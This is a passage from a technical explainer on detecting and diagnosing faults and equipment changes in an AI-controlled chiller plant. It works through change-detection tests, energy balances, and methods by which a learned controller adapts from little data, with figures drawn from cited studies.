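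According to run-length tables from SAS, a statistical software company, this test takes an average of 10.4 readings, or 52 minutes at five-minute sampling, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A single sum gives a false alarm every 931 readings on average, or about 78 hours. Running the upward and downward sums together halves the average interval between false alarms to 465 readings, or about 39 hours. The next table compares the pair of sums with the simple alarm on single scores.

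| True shift, in standard deviations | Average time to alarm, two cumulative sums | Average time to alarm, single scores beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 39 hours | 31 hours |
| 0.5 | 3.2 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 1 | 52 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |

One false alarm every 39 hours is already a nuisance. If engineers monitored 50 independent residuals this way, one for each of BCOOLER's observations, they would get a false alarm about every 47 minutes. Raising $h$ by one unit multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two readings to the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift. With $h$ at about 9, the 50 residuals together would again give one false alarm about every 39 hours, and detection would take about an hour and a half.

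### Why plant data make these figures optimistic

The calculations assume that each residual is independent of the one before. Plant data rarely meet this condition, as Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*. If sensors take readings faster than the plant recovers from a disturbance, it affects several readings in a row. A run of high scores may then reflect one passing event, such as a burst of demand for cooling. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) warn in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that tests designed for independent data, including the cumulative sum, can be seriously misleading when the data are correlated.

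In *Guidelines for Applying Statistical Process Control Method to Monitor the Temperature*, Kandananond (2013) simulated how correlation between successive readings affects false alarms in a test that tracks a weighted average of past readings. False alarms came every 220 readings on average when the readings were independent, every 54 at a correlation of 0.4, and every 25 at 0.6. With a reading every five minutes, the average time between false alarms would fall from about 18 hours to about 2. Successive temperature readings from a real ceramic furnace had a correlation of 0.73.

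One remedy is to test $x_t - \varphi x_{t-1}$ instead of $x_t$, where $x_t$ is the deviation at time $t$ and $\varphi$ is the correlation between successive deviations. This subtracts the part of each deviation that the previous one predicts, which restores independence but weakens the signal. After a lasting shift of size $\tau$, the first tested value contains all of $\tau$, but later values contain only $(1 - \varphi)\tau$ because the previous deviation has shifted too. With $\varphi = 0.6$, 40% of the shift remains in those later values. The standard deviation of the noise also falls to 80% of its former value, so a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. By the table above, detection then takes about three hours instead of 52 minutes.

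Larsen and colleagues search a moving window of these values for the expected pattern, a large first error followed by smaller ones. In their simulations, the method detected shifts about as well as a properly tuned cumulative sum and was more likely to date them correctly, which helps match an alarm to an entry in a maintenance log. Chahine and Noura predict a sensor's reading from its neighbours, which avoids the fading because the sensor's own past is not an input. Those residuals can still be correlated. A practical safeguard is to replay several fault-free months and raise $h$ until false alarms are rare enough.

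### Faults that feedback hides

Faults are harder to detect in a closed loop because feedback reduces their effect, as *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) points out. In the earlier example of a fouled chiller, a monitor on the water temperature would have detected nothing. Chahine and Noura cite a simulation in which researchers made a room thermometer read 2°C too high. The controller cooled the room until the reading was normal again, and the anomaly showed up in the position of the cooling valve.

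Monitors have to track how hard the equipment works as well as the temperatures it maintains. But extra work can have several causes. For example, fouled tubes and a chiller thermometer that reads 2°F high can raise power use by the same amount.

An *energy balance* can distinguish them. The heat a chiller passes to its condenser water should equal the heat it takes from the chilled water plus the heat from the compressor's electricity. Suppose a building needs 400 tons of cooling and the chilled water flows at 960 gallons per minute. Heat in tons is the flow times the temperature difference in °F, divided by 24, so the water warms by 10°F on its way round the building. The compressor draws 260 kW, equivalent to 74 tons.

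| | Fouled tubes | Chiller's thermometer reads 2°F high |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at the chiller's outlet | 44°F | 44°F |
| Reading in the common supply pipe | 44°F | 42°F |
| Reading of the returning water | 54°F | 52°F |
| Chilled-water heat calculated from the chiller's readings | 400 tons | 320 tons |
| Compressor heat | 74 tons | 74 tons |
| Heat measured in the condenser water | 474 tons | 474 tons |
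| Missing heat | 0 tons | 80 tons |

If the tubes are fouled, the energy balance still closes because the instruments are right, whereas a faulty thermometer leaves a gap of 80 tons. A thermometer error of 0.5°F would leave a gap of only 20 tons, which a flow meter error of a few per cent could hide. The balance must also use the suspect sensor's reading. Chahine and Noura found that an energy balance at the point where outdoor and returning air mix failed to reveal a faulty thermometer further downstream.

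### Narrowing down the source

Maintenance and software records are the easiest evidence to obtain. Staff who clean a chiller, recalibrate a thermometer or install new software know the date and can tell the controller's engineers the same day, without waiting for a statistical test. If an alarm comes first, engineers can compare the estimated start of the change with the maintenance log and the software's version history. This comparison is less useful when a crew cleans the tubes and recalibrates the thermometers during the same shutdown, because engineers can't separate the two changes by date.

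The next check is to compare two thermometers in the same water, as Luo and colleagues did. A change in the difference between their readings is better evidence of a fault than the difference itself, because two correct thermometers can still differ slightly. The comparison shows only that one of them is wrong, and a technician needs a third instrument to tell which. Duplicate sensors also cost money and take up space, so *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units* (Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues, 2018) proposes calculating substitute readings from the physical relationships between existing sensors.

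One fault can disturb several residuals, because the faulty reading is also an input to the models for neighbouring sensors. Chahine and Noura rank sensors by their median daily score. In four simulations of a faulty supply-air thermometer, the thermometer ranked first whenever its error was 4°C, and first or second when the error was 2°C. They distinguish faulty sensors from faulty machinery by comparing each command with the resulting position, since a valve controlled using a faulty thermometer still reaches its commanded position unless the valve itself is stuck. The two kinds of fault formed separate groups in their tests.

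If doubt remains, engineers can run a small test by raising one setpoint by 1°F, holding the others fixed, and following the effect through the plant. If the setpoint read back from the chiller has not changed, the problem lies in the software or the communication link. If it has changed but the water temperature does not follow, the chiller or its internal loop needs attention. This test can reveal delays, caps and weakened effects, but not a constant thermometer error, which adds the same amount to readings before and after the change.

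Engineers can detect the effect of a test move quickly in temperatures but more slowly in power. If power readings have independent noise of 10 kW, engineers can measure the effect on power to within about 4 kW by taking 50 readings at each of two settings, but this takes more than eight hours.

### When a sensor fault matters

Some faults have too little effect to be worth acting on. In Saad Saoud's simulated building, sensor drift changed some ventilation decisions but hardly affected air quality, energy use or comfort. The study set limits in advance for what would count as a meaningful difference: 10% of decisions, 2 percentage points in the share of time above 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, or 1 point on a 100-point comfort scale. It then ran three controllers under 16 combinations of drift and missing data, and none of the 48 cases crossed any limit.

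Smoothing the readings made the decisions worse because the smoothed value reacted late to real changes in the air. A controller that used the median of its last three valid readings disagreed with one that knew the true concentration on 6.3% of decisions, up from 2.6% without smoothing.

These results don't show that sensor faults are harmless in general. Even with perfect information, the simulated controller left carbon dioxide above the threshold 41% of the time, compared with 48% with no control at all, so there was little benefit on that measure for a faulty sensor to remove. The drift also fluctuated around zero. Saad Saoud did not test a lasting error, such as the 2°F one at the chiller plant, and expects it could do more damage.

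Engineers can run a similar check on a learned controller before acting on an alarm. They compare the actions the policy outputs for the recorded readings with those it outputs for the corrected readings. If the actions barely differ, the repair can wait for the next scheduled maintenance.

### Detection without prior knowledge

The cumulative-sum test requires advance knowledge of the residuals' normal mean and standard deviation and the rough size of the shift to look for. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to develop methods that work without advance knowledge of when, how often or how much the environment will change. The best-known is MASTER, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published in 2021. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm, checks whether the rewards still fit that algorithm's theoretical guarantees, and restarts learning if they do not. In theory, its losses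 grow at the slowest possible rate as the run gets longer.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, argue that MASTER's alarms cannot go off in any realistic time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between expected and actual reward can never exceed 1, but their formulas put the lower of MASTER's two alarm thresholds at 5.2 or more for a run of a million steps. They prove that a run needs at least 1.24 billion steps before both alarms can go off, which would take about 11,800 years at one step every five minutes. By the same formulas, the more sensitive alarm could go off alone in a run of about 80 million steps, or 760 years. Without working alarms, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. In simulations of simple choice problems with sudden changes, algorithms that used standard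 change-detection tests did better than MASTER.

The same three researchers have since proposed a replacement, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), and report an error in MASTER's original proof that they believe cannot be repaired. Their method divides operation into episodes, which might be days on a plant. In most episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm runs undisturbed. At scheduled intervals, DARLING takes over for one episode and chooses every action at random. It uses the results only to test whether the average reward, or the probability of moving from one condition to another, has shifted for any combination of condition and action. If a test raises an alarm, DARLING clears its records and restarts the learning algorithm from scratch.

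The random episodes include actions that a good policy rarely takes because their estimated value is low. If one of these actions becomes the best choice after a cleaning, the ordinary data may never show it. In ten simulated tasks, each 50,000 episodes long, DARLING earned more reward than MASTER and the other methods compared whenever the changes were sudden, and it also did well with gradual drift.

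It is less clear that detection produced those gains. For an illustrative task with 100 conditions, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, DARLING's formula initially schedules about one random episode in 1,200. In the fastest-changing tests, the task changed every 76 episodes on average. With random episodes that rare, most changes would have been followed by another change before any random episode took place. The learning algorithm inside DARLING may account for part of its advantage. The theory also assumes enough time between changes to detect each one, and the experiments violated that assumption in almost every case.

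The criticism of MASTER comes from a group with a competing method, but anyone can check the criticism's arithmetic. It applies only to MASTER's tests, not to all change detection. DARLING does not yet suit a chiller plant either, because 50,000 episodes of one day each would take 137 years, and a day of random settings could leave a building without cooling. Plant engineers also have no reason to give up prior knowledge. They know which thermometers share a pipe, when the last cleaning was and how much power it saved, and this knowledge makes detection within hours plausible.

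### Choosing a response

The threshold for an alarm should depend on the response it triggers. If the response is to compare two thermometers, which takes minutes, a false alarm every few days is tolerable. Discarding a policy and learning a new one takes much more work, so it should require much stronger evidence.

Retraining can also hide a cause that someone should have fixed. In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicted the pressure drop of exhaust gas across an air preheater at a 660 MW coal-fired power station. Under their rule, the network needed an update when its average daily error stayed above twice the test error three times in a row. A network trained on January data passed that limit between 7 and 10 April, and they updated it with data in batches of five or eight days. But the January data had a reading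 every ten minutes, while the April data had one every eight minutes. Ashraf and colleagues list both this difference and changes in the process as possible causes of the higher error. If the sampling interval was the cause, it would have been better to correct the data.

Handing control to the fallback controller buys time but does not repair a sensor, and the fallback controller may rely on the same faulty thermometer. The table matches each source to a response. (How re-estimation and retraining work with little data is a separate question.)

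| Source | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer that only reports has drifted | Its reading moves away from its neighbours'; power stays the same | Correct the reading in software, then recalibrate the thermometer |
| The chiller's own thermometer has drifted | Its reading stays at the setpoint; the supply reading moves and the energy balance no longer closes | Recalibrate it, and at the same time remove any setpoint correction the controller has learned |
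| The tubes have fouled | Power rises; the energy balance still closes | Clean them when the saving justifies it; until then, re-estimate the chiller's efficiency |
| A crew has cleaned the tubes | The maintenance log has an entry; power falls | Re-estimate the chiller's efficiency |
| A valve or fan has stuck | Its position does not match the command | Repair it, with the fallback controller in charge until then if necessary |
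| An update has changed a limit or a unit | The version number is new; the accepted setpoint differs from the request | Correct the software, or give the model the command that the equipment receives |
| An update has changed a delay or the tuning of a loop | The version number is new; a test move takes effect earlier or later than before | Re-estimate the delay or the loop's response |
| The owner has replaced a machine, or many effects have changed at once | Several residuals shift; test moves no longer match the model | Retrain, with the fallback controller in charge if a limit is at risk |
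| Nobody can find the cause | The alarm persists after every check | Hand over to the fallback controller if a limit is at risk; otherwise keep investigating |

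## How can a controller adapt from little data?

Estimating one changed number takes far less data than retraining a network. Suppose a technician has recalibrated a chiller's outlet thermometer, and the controller needs to learn the new gap between the setpoint it requests and the temperature in the supply pipe. If each reading of that gap has random noise of 0.5°F, the average of $n$ independent readings has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of

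$0.5/\sqrt{n}$ °F

After 25 readings, or about two hours at five-minute intervals, the uncertainty in the estimated gap is 0.1°F. After only four readings it is 0.25°F, which is small enough to show that a 2°F gap has closed and that the controller should request 45°F instead of 47°F. In the earlier example, daily retraining took 60 days to halve the same error.

A neural network has many more parameters to learn. One layer of 50 neurons connected to BCOOLER's 62 inputs would have 3,100 weights. A network needs weeks of records, although the data requirement does not grow strictly in proportion to the number of weights. Luo and colleagues had only about 10,000 records a month.

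The two-hour figure is a best case because successive readings are rarely independent. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.6, 25 of them hold about as much information as six independent ones. Reaching 0.1°F then takes about 100 readings, or eight hours. Estimating a second unknown can take far longer. Engineers would need 2,500 independent readings, or nearly nine days, to learn a thermometer's gain error to within one percentage point by comparing it with an accurate thermometer nearby in water that varies by about 1°F.

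This approach also fails if something other than the offset has changed, so diagnosis has to come before adaptation. On a hot afternoon, a fouled chiller at full output may deliver water 2°F above its setpoint. An estimator whose only unknown is an offset will treat this as a thermometer error and lower the request to 43°F, which achieves nothing while the compressor is at its limit. When the load falls in the evening, the water will be 2°F too cold until the estimate recovers.

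### Updating an estimate with every reading

A plain average suits a single change on a known date. For drift, or for changes that nobody reported, engineers have long used *recursive least squares*, which adjusts an estimate after every reading. For one offset $b$ and a new reading $y_t$, the rule is

$b_t = b_{t-1} + K_t(y_t - b_{t-1})$

With $K_t = 1/t$, this is the ordinary average, which reacts more slowly as readings accumulate. A *forgetting factor* $\lambda$, slightly below 1, prevents that by multiplying the weight of every past reading by $\lambda$ at each step. The gain $K_t$ then settles at $1 - \lambda$. The table shows the effect on the offset estimate, again with independent noise of 0.5°F and a reading every five minutes.

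| Forgetting factor | Typical error while the offset is constant | Time to remove 90% of the error after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.17°F | 55 minutes |
| 0.96 | 0.07°F | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 0.99 | 0.04°F | 19 hours |

Forgetting old data faster helps the estimate keep up with changes in the plant but makes it noisier. The best forgetting rate depends on how fast the plant changes, which the next section covers. If the maintenance log gives the date of a sudden change, engineers can avoid this tradeoff by restarting the average on that date.

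With several unknowns, the estimate becomes a vector $\theta$ and the gain depends on a matrix $P$ that records how uncertain each part of the estimate is:

$K_t = P_{t-1}x_t \,/\, (\lambda + x_t^\top P_{t-1}x_t)$

$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + K_t(y_t - x_t^\top \theta_{t-1})$

$P_t = (P_{t-1} - K_t x_t^\top P_{t-1})/\lambda$

In the earlier pump example, $x_t$ holds the load and the pump speed, $y_t$ is the plant's power, and $\theta$ holds the two coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each reading corrects the coefficients in proportion to the prediction error, and the corrections are largest where the uncertainty is greatest. The method needs only a few readings per unknown if the inputs vary enough, and the arithmetic takes almost no time.

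The method is least reliable when pump speed and load don't vary independently. If the pump speed follows the load exactly for a day, no reading helps to separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$, but the method still divides the recorded variance by $\lambda$ at every reading. With $\lambda = 0.96$, 288 readings multiply the variance in the direction that would separate the two coefficients by more than 100,000. Noise in the first reading with a slightly different pump speed can then make both estimates badly wrong.

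Böling, Seborg and Hespanha, in *Multi-Model Control of a Simulated pH Neutralization Process*, deal with this by suspending forgetting during quiet periods. They set $\lambda$ to 1 unless an error signal is at least ten times its normal size, so old data keep their weight until there are new data that could replace them. This rule would miss slow fouling on a plant, because fouling never produces an error that large in a single step.

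### Choosing among stored models

That study is mainly about a different method, in which the controller picks from a bank of models prepared in advance. The simulated plant is a tank that mixes acid, base and a buffer solution, and the controller holds the acidity (pH) at a setpoint by adjusting the flow of base. When the unmeasured buffer flow changes, the same adjustment can move the pH several times as far as before.

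The bank covers 21 values for the strength of that response and 59 values for a constant disturbance, which makes 1,239 models. After each reading, the program updates a score for every model $i$ from its latest prediction error $\varepsilon_i$:

$\pi_i(k) = \lambda\pi_i(k-1) + (1-\lambda)\varepsilon_i(k)^2$

The controller switches to the model with the lowest score, and to that model's control settings, only when the current model's score is more than twice as high. Without this margin, noise could make the controller switch back and forth between similar models.

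Including disturbances in the bank matters because a disturbance can look like a change in the plant. If the bank contained only response strengths, the program would treat a burst of extra acid as a stronger or weaker response and pick the wrong settings.

Böling and colleagues compared two versions of this method with two fixed controllers and a re-tuning controller. The re-tuning controller waits until performance is poor, collects data for ten minutes and then fits a new model. The table gives the total absolute error over each set of tests (lower is better).

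| Controller | Linear model, normal response | Linear model, strong response | Full pH simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned for the normal response | 18.8 | 39.8 | 192.8 |
| Fixed, tuned for a strong response | 41.4 | 27.9 | 167.6 |
| Switching, forgetting triggered by prediction errors | 18.2 | 40.7 | 130.9 |
| Switching, forgetting triggered by distance from the setpoint | 17.5 | 33.2 | 95.1 |
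| Re-tuning after ten minutes of data | 18.7 | 64.6 | 164.7 |

In the full simulation, the controller tuned for the normal response became unstable after the first disturbance. The better switching controller had about half the total error of either fixed controller. But in the strong-response test, the fixed controller designed for that condition did best, so switching is useful when the condition isn't known in advance.

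A chiller plant could have a bank of 75 models, for example, covering every combination of five levels of fouling, five thermometer offsets and three software versions. The time needed to choose between models depends on how much their predictions differ. If two models' predictions differ by 20 kW and the power readings have independent noise of 10 kW, about three readings favour the right model by 100 to 1. If they differ by 5 kW, it takes about 37 readings, or three hours at one reading every five minutes.

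A bank of stored models makes old records useful, because a model fitted after the last cleaning can be reused after the next one. But the bank covers only conditions someone has already stored. If a plant develops a fault outside the bank, the program will pick the closest match and may keep it for a long time. It also can't distinguish between conditions that predict the same readings, such as fouled tubes and a misreading chiller thermometer when power is the only measurement.

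### Training a model to be corrected

*Meta-learning* uses many related problems to prepare a model that can learn a new one quickly. For a model of a plant with weights $\theta$, the training procedure takes a stretch of consecutive records and splits it in two. It uses the first $M$ records to make one small correction, called a gradient step:

$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta;\ \text{last } M \text{ records})$

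Here $L$ is the prediction error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The procedure then measures the prediction error of the corrected weights $\theta'$ on the next $K$ records and changes the original $\theta$ to reduce that error. Unlike ordinary training, it optimizes $\theta$ for accuracy after one correction rather than before it.

The one-offset case shows what the model learns from its training problems. Suppose that offsets in training vary around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$, and that readings have noise $\sigma$. If the procedure also learns the step size, the best step removes a fraction

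$\alpha = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M)$

of the average error in the last $M$ readings. With $\tau$ = 2°F, $\sigma$ = 0.5°F and $M$ = 25, the fraction is 99.8%. With $\tau$ = 0.1°F, it is 50%, because in that training set an apparent offset was as likely to be noise as a real change. A model trained on such a steady plant would correct only half of a 2°F jump.

In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) tested this method on a real six-legged robot small enough to hold in one hand. Each side's three legs shared a motor, so each action was a pair of speed setpoints, which a computer sent ten times a second. They collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and artificial turf. At every step in the tests, the program updated the model's weights with the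 latest data, used the model to plan the next movements, carried out one action and reset the weights to their trained values.

The tests included changes that the robot had not met in training. It lost a leg, climbed slopes, pulled loads and received miscalibrated estimates of its own pose, a sensor fault. Nagabandi and colleagues compared the meta-trained model with two versions of an ordinary model, one that stayed fixed and one corrected by gradient steps during the test. The meta-trained model followed the intended paths substantially better than either.

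On the three training surfaces, adaptation brought no clear benefit. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, the meta-trained model had the lower error in five, the fixed model had the lower error in six, and they tied in one. In separate simulations, updating an ordinary model with gradient steps sometimes gave worse results than leaving it unchanged, so quick correction seems to need a model trained for it.

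Because the model resets after each step, false records can mislead it only while they remain among the last $M$. An error like the one at the Indiana house, where sunshine appeared to cool the building, could not build up over a month. The reset also prevents the model from building up correct information over time. The simulated robots used the last 16 or 32 records, and 32 records at a chiller plant cover less than three hours. A slow loss of efficiency could stay below the noise in every such window.

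The larger obstacle is getting a training set with enough variety. In a simulated test with a robot arm, the model trained without disturbing forces adapted worst, and the one trained on the widest range of forces adapted best. A single plant's log might contain only one cleaning and two recalibrations, so engineers would have to pool logs from many plants or simulate the changes.

### Letting recent history identify the plant

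A policy can also adapt without changing its weights. One method, *in-context adaptation*, gives the policy a record of recent observations, actions and rewards along with the current readings. The policy is trained on histories from many different plants and learns which actions suit each kind of history. The two-legged robot whose policy formed an internal summary of the robot's recent responses worked in much this way.

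For the recalibrated thermometer, the policy must have learned two patterns. If recent requests for 47°F produced supply water at 45°F, it should request 47°F again. If the same requests produced water at 47°F, it should request 45°F. Run and Ding suggest using this kind of comparison to test whether a policy really adapts in context. The tester pairs the same current reading with two different histories and checks that the action changes in the right direction and the result improves.

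One training method, *algorithm distillation*, records another learning program as it improves at many tasks, then trains a network to predict that program's next action from the history so far. The network can learn how to improve as well as the final behaviour. At run time, it needs only enough recent records to distinguish one plant from another, and adapting takes no longer than computing an action.

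After a change, however, the history mixes records of the plant as it was with records of the plant as it is now. Run and Ding describe several problems this causes. The examples in the table apply them to a chiller plant.

| Failure | Example at a chiller plant |
|---|---|
| Stale imitation | Low-power days with a 47°F setpoint fill the history, so the policy copies that setpoint after the thermometer repair |
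| Context inertia | A month of old records outweighs three hours of new ones, so the policy responds late |
| Action mismatch | A software update changes the units of a request, so a sensible plan produces the wrong command |
| Retrieval of invalid records | A search for days with similar weather returns days from before the last cleaning |
| Over-forgetting | The history no longer includes last winter, so the policy has to work out again which actions have no effect when the compressors are off |

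A longer history can therefore make a policy worse. Suppose the policy in effect averages the thermometer gap over its whole history, and a repair removes a 2°F gap. Two hours later, a policy with a one-day history still estimates the gap at 1.8°F, and the error takes a day to disappear. With a 30-day history, it takes a month. A trained network can do better than an average, but only if it has learned to give old records less weight when they conflict with new ones.

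A controller cannot learn when to stop trusting old data from training histories in which nothing changes. Run and Ding point out that a dataset covering thousands of tasks can still teach a policy to trust everything in its history if each history comes from one unchanging task. Some training histories need a change partway through that makes the previously successful action wrong. For a chiller, a simulator could model cleaning the tubes or repairing a thermometer in the middle of a recorded week.

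Run and Ding also recommend testing a policy with its full history and then with only the history since the change, to measure how much harm the older data does. In most of the environments they discuss, only the experimenter knows when the change happened. At a plant, the maintenance log and software version often show the date, so engineers could also cut the history during normal operation. They would need to store the removed data in case earlier conditions return. Run and Ding present these failures as mechanisms to test for and do not estimate how common each one is in practice.

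### Correcting a simulator

If engineers have an approximate simulator, the controller can learn only the simulator's errors and then practise in the corrected version. The correction is a *residual model*, a small network that predicts the difference between what the simulator expects and what the real system does:

$\text{prediction} = f_{\text{simulator}}(s, a) + f_{\text{residual}}(s, a)$

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. The simulator treats the drone as a point mass and ignores drag and motor delays. During flight, three small networks learn the difference between measured and predicted acceleration, and the program averages their outputs. The networks learn from only the last two seconds of flight for hovering (100 records) or the last five seconds for following a path (250 records).

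Every five seconds, the program retrains the policy in the corrected simulator and sends the new version to the drone. Each update uses 45,000 simulated steps and takes about 1.5 seconds on a desktop graphics card. It is fast partly because the simulator is *differentiable*, meaning that the program can calculate directly how a small change in the policy would alter the reward, instead of estimating it from many trials.

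The researchers used a more realistic simulator in place of the real drone. They applied a constant push in all three directions and measured how far the drone ended up from its hovering point.

| Push in each direction | Original policy | Fixed policy with an estimate of the push | Policy retrained in the corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 m | 0.013 m | 0.015 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.328 m | 0.009 m | 0.008 m |
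| 2 m/s² | 1.228 m | 0.231 m | 0.105 m |

The fixed policy in the middle had trained for about two hours on pushes of up to 1 m/s² and received a running estimate of the current push as an input. Within that range, it did as well as the retrained policy. On a circular path without any push, it was more accurate, with an average error of 0.058 m compared with 0.167 m for the retrained policy. It crashed at 2 m/s², so retraining mattered when the push exceeded the range covered in training.

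Pan and colleagues then flew real drones. They attached a stand to one, which raised its weight from 190 to 260 grams, and blew air at it with a fan. The hovering policy compensated after two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds. A larger drone, whose policy had been trained in the simple simulator, learned to follow a figure-eight within two updates, or ten seconds of flight. They report these real flights only as plots of individual runs, and the error figures above all come from simulation.

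Adapting in ten seconds is less surprising given how little had changed. A constant push amounts to three unknown numbers, one for each direction, and 100 records can determine them well. The fan and the unbalanced stand were harder because their force depended on the drone's movement.

The method's weakness, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the policy and the residual model depend on each other. The policy determines which data the residual model receives, and the residual model determines the next policy, so a bias in one can spread to the other. If the drone has only hovered, the residual model has no data on fast flight, and a policy retrained for fast flight would rely on extrapolation.

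A chiller plant would also need a faster simulator. The one Chervonyi and colleagues built takes about ten seconds per step, so a single update of 45,000 steps would take more than five days on one processor. Collecting 250 records at five-minute intervals would take only 21 hours.

### When more than a few numbers have changed

Mallick and colleagues try a small correction before refitting the controller's model. In their simulated heating network, the controller plans with a neural network. After three days of abnormal performance, reinforcement learning adjusts penalties and safety margins in the controller's objective without changing the neural network. If that stops helping, the program refits the neural network with new data.

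In one test, the applied supply temperature was always 1°C lower than the controller had requested. The adjustments made the controller more cautious about its limits, which restored acceptable performance after eight days, including three days before the fault began and three days of waiting. Estimating the offset directly might have taken only hours if the plant had a thermometer at the right point, but making the controller more cautious doesn't require anyone to know the cause. After a large shift in heat demand, caution was not enough, and only refitting the network restored performance.

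Retraining a policy directly takes much more data. Many reinforcement-learning methods store past experience in a *replay buffer* and draw training examples from it at random or by how surprising they are. After the equipment changes, the most surprising examples may be the outdated ones. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate how much the change has altered the value of each stored action and favour old examples where it has barely changed. At a chiller plant, examples from cold weather with the compressors off would stay useful after a cleaning, unlike those from hot afternoons.

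Duan and colleagues changed friction and joint damping in a simulation of a running robot halfway through training. After the largest change, the average reward was 9,856 with their method, 8,044 with the best alternative and 5,204 with the standard method of prioritising surprising records. All the methods performed about equally well when nothing changed. But those averages cover the 100,000 steps after the change, which would take 347 days at a chiller plant with one step every five minutes.

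Training in a simulator first can shorten adaptation. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated chemical reactor, then continued its training on a simulated reactor with 2.5% less volume. It did better than a policy trained only on the second reactor. The difference between the reactors was much smaller than many changes in real equipment.

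*Continual learning* aims to learn new conditions without losing old ones. Bekal, Ghareeb and Pujari (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control*, tested it for heating and cooling in a simulated building with a heat pump. They used a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network, to turn a task number into the weights for a model of the building. A penalty in training discourages changes to the weights it produces for earlier tasks, so the hypernetwork works somewhat like a bank of stored models. The policy trains on steps in the simulated building and on extra steps that the model generates.

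The policy first controlled only the heat pump's output, then also a fan and a circulation pump, and finally only the heat pump again. For this last stage, Bekal and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch using the remembered model. The new policy converged within five episodes, faster than a policy without a model. During the second task, however, performance suddenly dropped after a stable period, which they attribute to instability in the hypernetwork's training.

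Five episodes are 6,720 steps, or about 23 days at five-minute intervals. The experiment was easier than controlling a real plant because the program received the task number, so it never had to detect the change, and because the building's physics stayed the same throughout. The result is encouraging for an owner who adds or removes a control, but it has little bearing on fouling.

### Seconds on a robot, days on a plant

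The table converts these results to the rate at which a chiller plant produces data.

| Result | Records or steps | Time in the original test | Time at five-minute intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer offset (calculated) | 25 | – | 2 hours |
| One meta-learning correction (simulated robots) | 16 or 32 | – | 1.3 or 2.7 hours |
| Two policy updates on the quadrotor | 500 | 10 seconds | 42 hours |
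| Return to an earlier task in a simulated building | 6,720 | – | 23 days |
| Data for training the six-legged robot's model | 54,000 | 90 minutes | 188 days |
| Policy retraining on a simulated robot | 100,000 | – | 347 days |

The quadrotor result is less promising for a chiller plant than it looks from the number of records alone, because 500 records from a plant hold less information than 500 from a drone. A drone can tilt, climb and correct itself many times in the ten seconds it takes to collect 500 records. A plant takes 42 hours, which would be a reasonable time to adapt to a cleaning, but that period covers only two afternoons, probably with similar weather, and much of what happens depends on the building's occupants.

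The robots were also trained with unusually few constraints. The six-legged robot moved at random for 90 minutes while a simple program kept it inside the test area. A chiller plant cannot run at random for 188 days, and even brief experiments on it need safeguards. Luo and colleagues conclude that their controller, BCOOLER, had to adapt very quickly to changes in the plant, but they do not report how long it took to adjust to any particular change.

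After an autumn cleaning, engineers may have to wait until summer to collect the hot-weather data that a network needs from the clean plant. With a physical model that has few unknowns, they can estimate the new heat transfer coefficient $U$ from a few mild days in October, put it into the equations for the chiller, and calculate how much power the plant should draw in July. The calculated power will be wrong if the equations are inaccurate at high load, or if the tubes have fouled again by then.

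## How fast can the plant change before adaptation stops helping?

An adapting controller learns from slightly old data, so it lags behind a plant that keeps changing. The lag does little harm if the plant changes slowly. If the plant changes fast enough, a fixed policy does better, because the adapting controller gives up some performance to learn, and what it learns is out of date by the time it acts.

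### How much recent data to use

Suppose a chiller's outlet thermometer drifts by $d$ = 0.01°F a day. A controller estimates the current gap between the setpoint and the supply temperature by averaging daily figures from the last $n$ days. Changes in load and weather add noise of $\sigma$ = 0.5°F to each figure.

An average over $n$ days describes the plant as it was about $n/2$ days ago, so drift makes it wrong by about $dn/2$. Noise adds an error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The expected squared error is the sum of the two squares:

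$E(n) = d^2n^2/4 + \sigma^2/n$

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, at $d^2n/2 = \sigma^2/n^2$, which gives

$n = (2\sigma^2/d^2)^{1/3}$

With the numbers above, $n$ is the cube root of 5,000, or about 17 days. Drift then contributes an error of 0.085°F and noise 0.12°F, which combine to 0.15°F.

| Drift per day | Best window | Typical error |
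|---|---|---|
| 0.001°F | 79 days | 0.07°F |
| 0.01°F | 17 days | 0.15°F |
| 0.1°F | 4 days | 0.32°F |

Drift ten times as fast roughly doubles the error. Above about 0.7°F a day, including even yesterday's figure makes the estimate worse, so the best estimate is today's figure alone. The window length does not have to be exact, though. At 0.01°F a day, a window of 10 or 30 days gives an error of 0.17 or 0.18°F, hardly worse than the best window.

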